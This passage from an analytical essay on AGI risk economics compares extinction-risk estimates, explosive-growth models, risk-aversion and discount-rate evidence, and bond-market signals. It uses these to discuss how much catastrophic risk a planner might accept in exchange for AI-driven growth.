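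| AI experts, mid-2026 | The same | By 2100 | Rapid AI progress to 2030 | Median 10% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Extinction | Next ten years | None | Over 10% |
| Williams, 2026 | Extinction | Next three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown | Reportedly 70% |

None of these estimates gives the chance that everyone dies if somebody builds AGI, which is the input the models need. The 10% estimate is conditional on rapid progress, the most suitable condition of the group, but it covers a much milder event. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters thought a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity was five to six times as likely as extinction, and AI specialists thought it was four times as likely. If similar ratios applied to the newer survey, its 10% would imply an extinction risk of about 2%.

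Individual estimates range from under 0.01% (Yann LeCun) to over 95% (Eliezer Yudkowsky), and they describe different outcomes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the safety researcher Paul Christiano at 46%, which was his probability that humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance that most people die in that time at 20%. The same list gives 10–20% for Geoffrey Hinton, while Growiec and Prettner give about 50%. Hinton has stated both figures, the higher as his own view and the lower after allowing for the opinions of people who disagree.

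*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates extinction from irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment, and argues that each needs its own evidence. People live in many places and circumstances, so an argument for extinction has to explain why nobody would survive or recover. Disempowered people might still live in material comfort. The models give extinction a value of zero, so including disempowerment in p(doom) overstates the loss. If the bad outcome were half as good as a future without AGI, the cut-off would rise from 4.9% to 9.3%.

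There is also no agreed list of ways AI could cause a catastrophe. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) contrast this with drug testing, where doctors know what liver damage looks like and only have to find out how often a drug causes it. They propose that one team write detailed disaster scenarios and that insurance underwriters separately estimate the probability and cost of each. This could raise estimates of the risk by uncovering new dangers, or lower them by showing how many things would have to go wrong.

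Asking AI systems for estimates adds little information. Kauk put the 2023 survey question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and their answers varied much less than the researchers' did. Kauk thinks the models are probably averaging what people have written. More expensive models gave somewhat higher answers.

### How fast growth could be

Daron Acemoglu's low estimate is that AI will raise productivity by roughly 0.7% in total over ten years, or 0.07% a year. He multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that he takes AI to affect in that time, about 4.6%, by the reduction in their cost, about 14%. The calculation uses studies of what AI could do in about 2023, and models can now do far more. It also leaves out AI's effect on research.

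*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models two feedback loops that counter the slowdown in growth as new ideas get harder to find. Better technology in one field helps researchers in others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these loops are together strong enough to overcome the rising difficulty. In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5% of other sectors leads to a singularity within six years.

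Whether AI research has reached that point is partly measurable. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without more researchers or computing power. The condition is

direct effect + (effect of algorithms on AI capability × effect of capability on research) > 1

Each effect is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The direct effect is how much existing algorithms help or hinder the search for better ones. If the total effect is above 1, a 1% improvement in algorithms speeds up further improvement by more than 1%, so the growth rate rises. On one measure of capability, this requires each one-point gain to raise research productivity by at least 15%. A rough estimate for the period since coding agents arrived is 9%, and it has been rising. Even above the threshold, AI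 might become much better at improving AI without becoming equally good at other work in the economy.

The main argument for slower growth is that bottlenecks limit output. Suppose software makes up 2% of the economy and is a poor substitute for everything else. Even an unlimited supply of it would then make people only about 2% richer, because output would depend on the other 98%. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Jones and Tonetti call such bottlenecks "weak links" and include them in a model based on American economic history. According to Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), the paper suggests output will be 4% higher by 2040, with an explosion perhaps detectable after 2100. Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario has growth of 13% by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). The blogger expects at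 least 30%, because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones assumes.

Trammell and Korinek reach the opposite conclusion about full automation of production. They expect it to raise growth dramatically, even if people still did the research. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how long some tasks will still need people.

Most forecasts in surveys are well below explosive growth. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. The median forecast in every group was growth of about 2.5% a year. Economists expected 3.5% if AI surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, a scenario they gave a 14% chance. The experts disagreed more about what such AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive.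 In the institute's later survey, *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected rich countries to grow by 5% in 2050 after rapid AI progress, with a one-in-ten chance of at least 10%.

The next table puts these growth rates into Jones's one-time gamble, assuming each lasts for ever, growth without AGI is 2%, and AI doesn't lengthen lives.

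| Growth with AGI | Based on | Risk cut-off, γ = 1 | Risk cut-off, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1% | Acemoglu's estimate, rounded up | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| 3.5% | Economists, rapid AI progress | 10% | 2.1% |
| 5% | AI experts, rapid AI progress | 18% | 3.2% |
| 10% | Jones | 36% | 4.9% |
| 30% | Growiec and Prettner | 67% | 6.3% |

Productivity data don't yet show explosive growth. *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026) gave the first estimate of growth in output per hour for the year to the third quarter of 2026, and *Productivity and Costs* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026) raised it from 2.1% to 2.4%. Output per hour has grown by 2.3% a year since late 2019, compared with 2.2% since 1947. These figures don't rule out explosive growth later, because firms need time to reorganise around a new technology and, in the models, the largest gains come only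 after nearly full automation.

The risks from AI may arrive before the growth. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, because breaking one link can damage the whole chain. An AI that only writes software could still help someone attack a bank or a virology laboratory. If Jones's planner took the whole extinction risk today but had to wait 30 years for growth to rise from 2% to 10%, the cut-off for γ = 2 would fall from 4.9% to 1.5%.

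### Risk aversion

Economists infer γ from several kinds of behaviour, including how much people work. If wages double and people keep working the same hours, an hour's pay buys twice as much, but each purchase adds less welfare because people are twice as rich. The value of an hour's pay is therefore multiplied by 2^(1−γ). If γ = 1, the value stays the same and people have no reason to change their hours. If γ = 2, it halves, so they should work much less. Wages have risen many times over while hours have fallen much less, which suggests that γ isn't far above 1. In 2006, Raj Chetty estimated γ from 33 studies of labour supply and found an average of about 1 and an upper limit of about 2.

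Saving gives another estimate. If people plan ahead, their consumption grows at the rate

(interest rate − ρ) / γ

where ρ is the discount rate. With γ = 2, a one-point rise in the interest rate makes planned consumption grow half a point faster, which is near the average response in published studies.

People's investments often imply higher values of γ. In a standard model, the share of wealth a person should hold in stocks is the extra return on stocks divided by the product of γ and the variance of that return. If stocks earn five percentage points a year more than safe bonds, with a standard deviation of 18%, someone who puts half their savings in stocks has a γ of about 3. But people's consumption varies much less than stock prices, and explaining the high return on stocks from consumption alone requires a γ above 10. Economists call this the equity premium puzzle, and many take it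 as a sign that the model is wrong.

All this evidence comes from fairly small changes in wealth. Suppose γ is 2 until consumption reaches twice today's level, and 1 after that. People's choices below that level would not reveal the change. Yet a planner offered an immediate 55-fold rise in consumption, instead of today's level for ever, would accept a 26% risk of extinction, compared with 14% if γ stayed at 2. Applying the evidence to extinction itself is an even larger extrapolation, because people who lose money on shares survive to spend what they have left. Jones's ten million simulations of safety spending don't capture this uncertainty, because they vary five other inputs and keep γ at 2.

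γ sets a person's attitudes to both risk and timing, so someone with γ = 2 dislikes a coin flip between half and double their usual consumption exactly as much as a year at half followed by a year at double. But people may tolerate uneven consumption over time and strongly dislike gambles, or the reverse.

Economists can separate the two with a method that Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin developed in 1989. A simplified version shows what this would do here. First, the planner works out the total welfare of each future as before, with W₀ for no AGI and W₁ for AGI that goes well. A second parameter, a, then measures extra aversion to gambling between whole futures, and the cut-off becomes

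δ* = 1 − (W₀/W₁)^(1−a)

With a = 0 this is the usual formula. With a = 0.5, the cut-off for 10% growth falls from 4.9% to 2.5% if γ = 2, and from 36% to 20% if γ = 1. If a is 1 or more, the planner refuses any risk of extinction. Separating the two roles could therefore make the planner accept more risk or less. If the true γ for people's dislike of uneven consumption were 1 rather than 2, moderate extra aversion to gambles (a = 0.5) would still leave a cut-off of 20%, about four times the original 4.9%.

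### The value of life and the discount rate

Estimates of the value of a statistical life come mostly from the extra wages people earn in dangerous jobs and from what they pay for safety. Using his earlier figures, Jones's range of $5 million to $15 million would make a year of life worth three to nine years of consumption.

A calculated willingness to pay can be far from what a country actually gives up. Jones reports an earlier study of Covid-19, by Robert Hall, Peter Klenow and himself, which found that people should have been willing to give up 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic deaths. The actual loss of output was nearly 4%. The comparison is rough because that loss prevented only some of the deaths.

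We can also test γ by looking at how the value of life changes with income. In Jones's model, a 1% rise in income raises the value of a statistical life by γ + 1/v per cent, where v is the value of a life-year. If v is 6, the rise is about 1.2% for γ = 1 and 2.2% for γ = 2. Most studies find between 0.5% and 1.5%, which fits γ = 1 better and so supports the planner who accepts more risk. The comparison is imperfect because rich and poor people also differ in health, safety laws and choice of jobs.

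Economists disagree about what counts as evidence for the discount rate, ρ. Some infer it from market returns. Others treat it as an ethical question and see no reason to value people less because they live later, apart from the chance that they won't exist. Nicholas Stern used 0.1% a year in his 2006 review of climate change, while William Nordhaus has often used 1.5%. A 2018 survey of about 200 experts on discounting, by Moritz Drupp and colleagues, found a median of 0.5%, a mean of 1.1% and a most common answer of zero. Growiec and Prettner's baseline of 3% is high compared with these figures. Jones's paper on safety spending uses about 1%.

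### What interest rates imply

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed in 2023 that bond markets could reveal whether investors expect AGI soon. If people expect to be much richer, an extra dollar later is worth less to them, so they want to borrow and spend now. If they expect to die, they also have little reason to save. Either way, lenders demand a higher real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation. In the standard model,

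real interest rate = ρ + γ × growth rate + yearly extinction risk

With a rate of time preference (ρ) of 1% and relative risk aversion (γ) of 1, ordinary growth of 2% implies a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% implies 31%. Expecting extinction also raises the rate, so a test based on interest rates can't distinguish between the two outcomes.

Real interest rates are far below such levels. Thirty-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded about 2.5% for much of 2025. Chow and colleagues argued from the low rates of 2023 that markets weren't expecting transformative AI within about 30 years. In support, they used data from several countries to show that real rates tend to be higher when people expect faster growth.

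The test works much better against near-certainty than against a modest probability. Suppose there is a chance p that, before a 30-year bond pays out, its owner will be dead or so rich that the payment is worthless to them. The bond loses at most a share p of its value, which raises its yearly yield by

−log(1 − p) / 30

A 10% chance of doom or explosive growth within 30 years would add 0.35 percentage points to interest rates, a 50% chance would add 2.3 points and a 90% chance would add 7.7 points. Low rates are therefore evidence against a 90% chance, but they provide almost no evidence about a 10% chance.

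Other forces easily move rates by a few tenths of a point. The yield on these bonds has risen about three points from slightly below zero at the end of 2021, which under the formula would imply a chance of nearly 60%. But central banks raised interest rates over that period to fight inflation, and governments borrowed heavily. AI might even lower rates if workers save more because they fear losing their jobs. Investors may also be wrong, and those who disagree with the market might have to wait decades to profit.

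### What consumption leaves out

In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) objects that consumption, utility and survival leave much of what makes a life good unspecified. She would also count health, security, relationships, meaning and people's control over their own lives. Some of these would have minimum levels, and no amount of wealth could make up for falling below them. She adds that satisfying people's preferences is a poor measure of welfare if AI has shaped those preferences.

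The models calculate flow utility from consumption alone, although it could include anything people care about. This matters because the gains are often small. With γ = 2 and 10% growth, Jones's good outcome is worth about 5% more than a future without AGI. If losing control over important decisions made every year of life 5% worse, that gain would disappear, and the planner would refuse even a perfectly safe AGI. The objection applies directly to Growiec and Prettner's cornucopia, which requires people to hand those decisions to machines.

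The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects wealth to grow faster than life satisfaction. The average life rating worldwide was 5.44 out of 10 in 2025, and the median forecasts for 2040 are mostly 5.5–5.6, however fast AI advances. Some forecasters mentioned unequal gains and a loss of purpose. These ratings may be a poor measure of progress, though, because people's standards can rise as their lives improve, so someone could be better off after a cure for cancer and still give the same rating.

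The panel was more optimistic about health, but far less so than the models that assume very long lives. The median expert expects American life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 if AI progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. An equivalent fall in mortality would raise Jones's cut-off for γ = 2 from 4.9% to about 10%, compared with 29% if mortality halved. In the rapid scenario, AI progress by 2030 may fall short of the AGI that Jones and Bostrom have in mind.

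### Ranges and directions

The ranges below reflect the evidence above and the values that the main models use. They are judgments, with no statistical meaning.

| Input | Plausible range | Effect of a higher value |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk if AGI is built | Under 1% to over 50% | Weakens the case for building AGI |
| Growth with AGI | 3–30% a year | Raises the acceptable risk, but only slightly above 10% growth if γ is 2 or more |
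| Growth without AGI | 1.7–2.5% a year, or 4–5% with powerful AI under human control | Lowers the acceptable risk |
| Risk aversion (γ) | 1–3 | Lowers the acceptable risk, much less if AI also lengthens lives |
| Extra aversion to gambles (a) | 0 to 1 or more | Lowers the acceptable risk, to zero at 1 |
| Value of a life-year | 3–9 years' consumption | Lowers the acceptable risk |
| Discount rate (ρ) | 0–3% a year | Raises the acceptable risk if γ is above 1 and AGI brings only consumption; lowers it if AGI greatly lengthens lives |
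| Extra years of life from AGI | 10 to over 1,000 | Raises the acceptable risk |
| Loss of agency or meaning after AGI | Unknown | Lowers the acceptable risk |
| Yearly fall in AGI risk from safety research | Unmeasured | Favours waiting at moderate rates; very slow and very fast progress both favour an early launch |
| Extinction risk from other causes | About 0.03–0.07% a year, from Metaculus and Ord | Favours an earlier launch |
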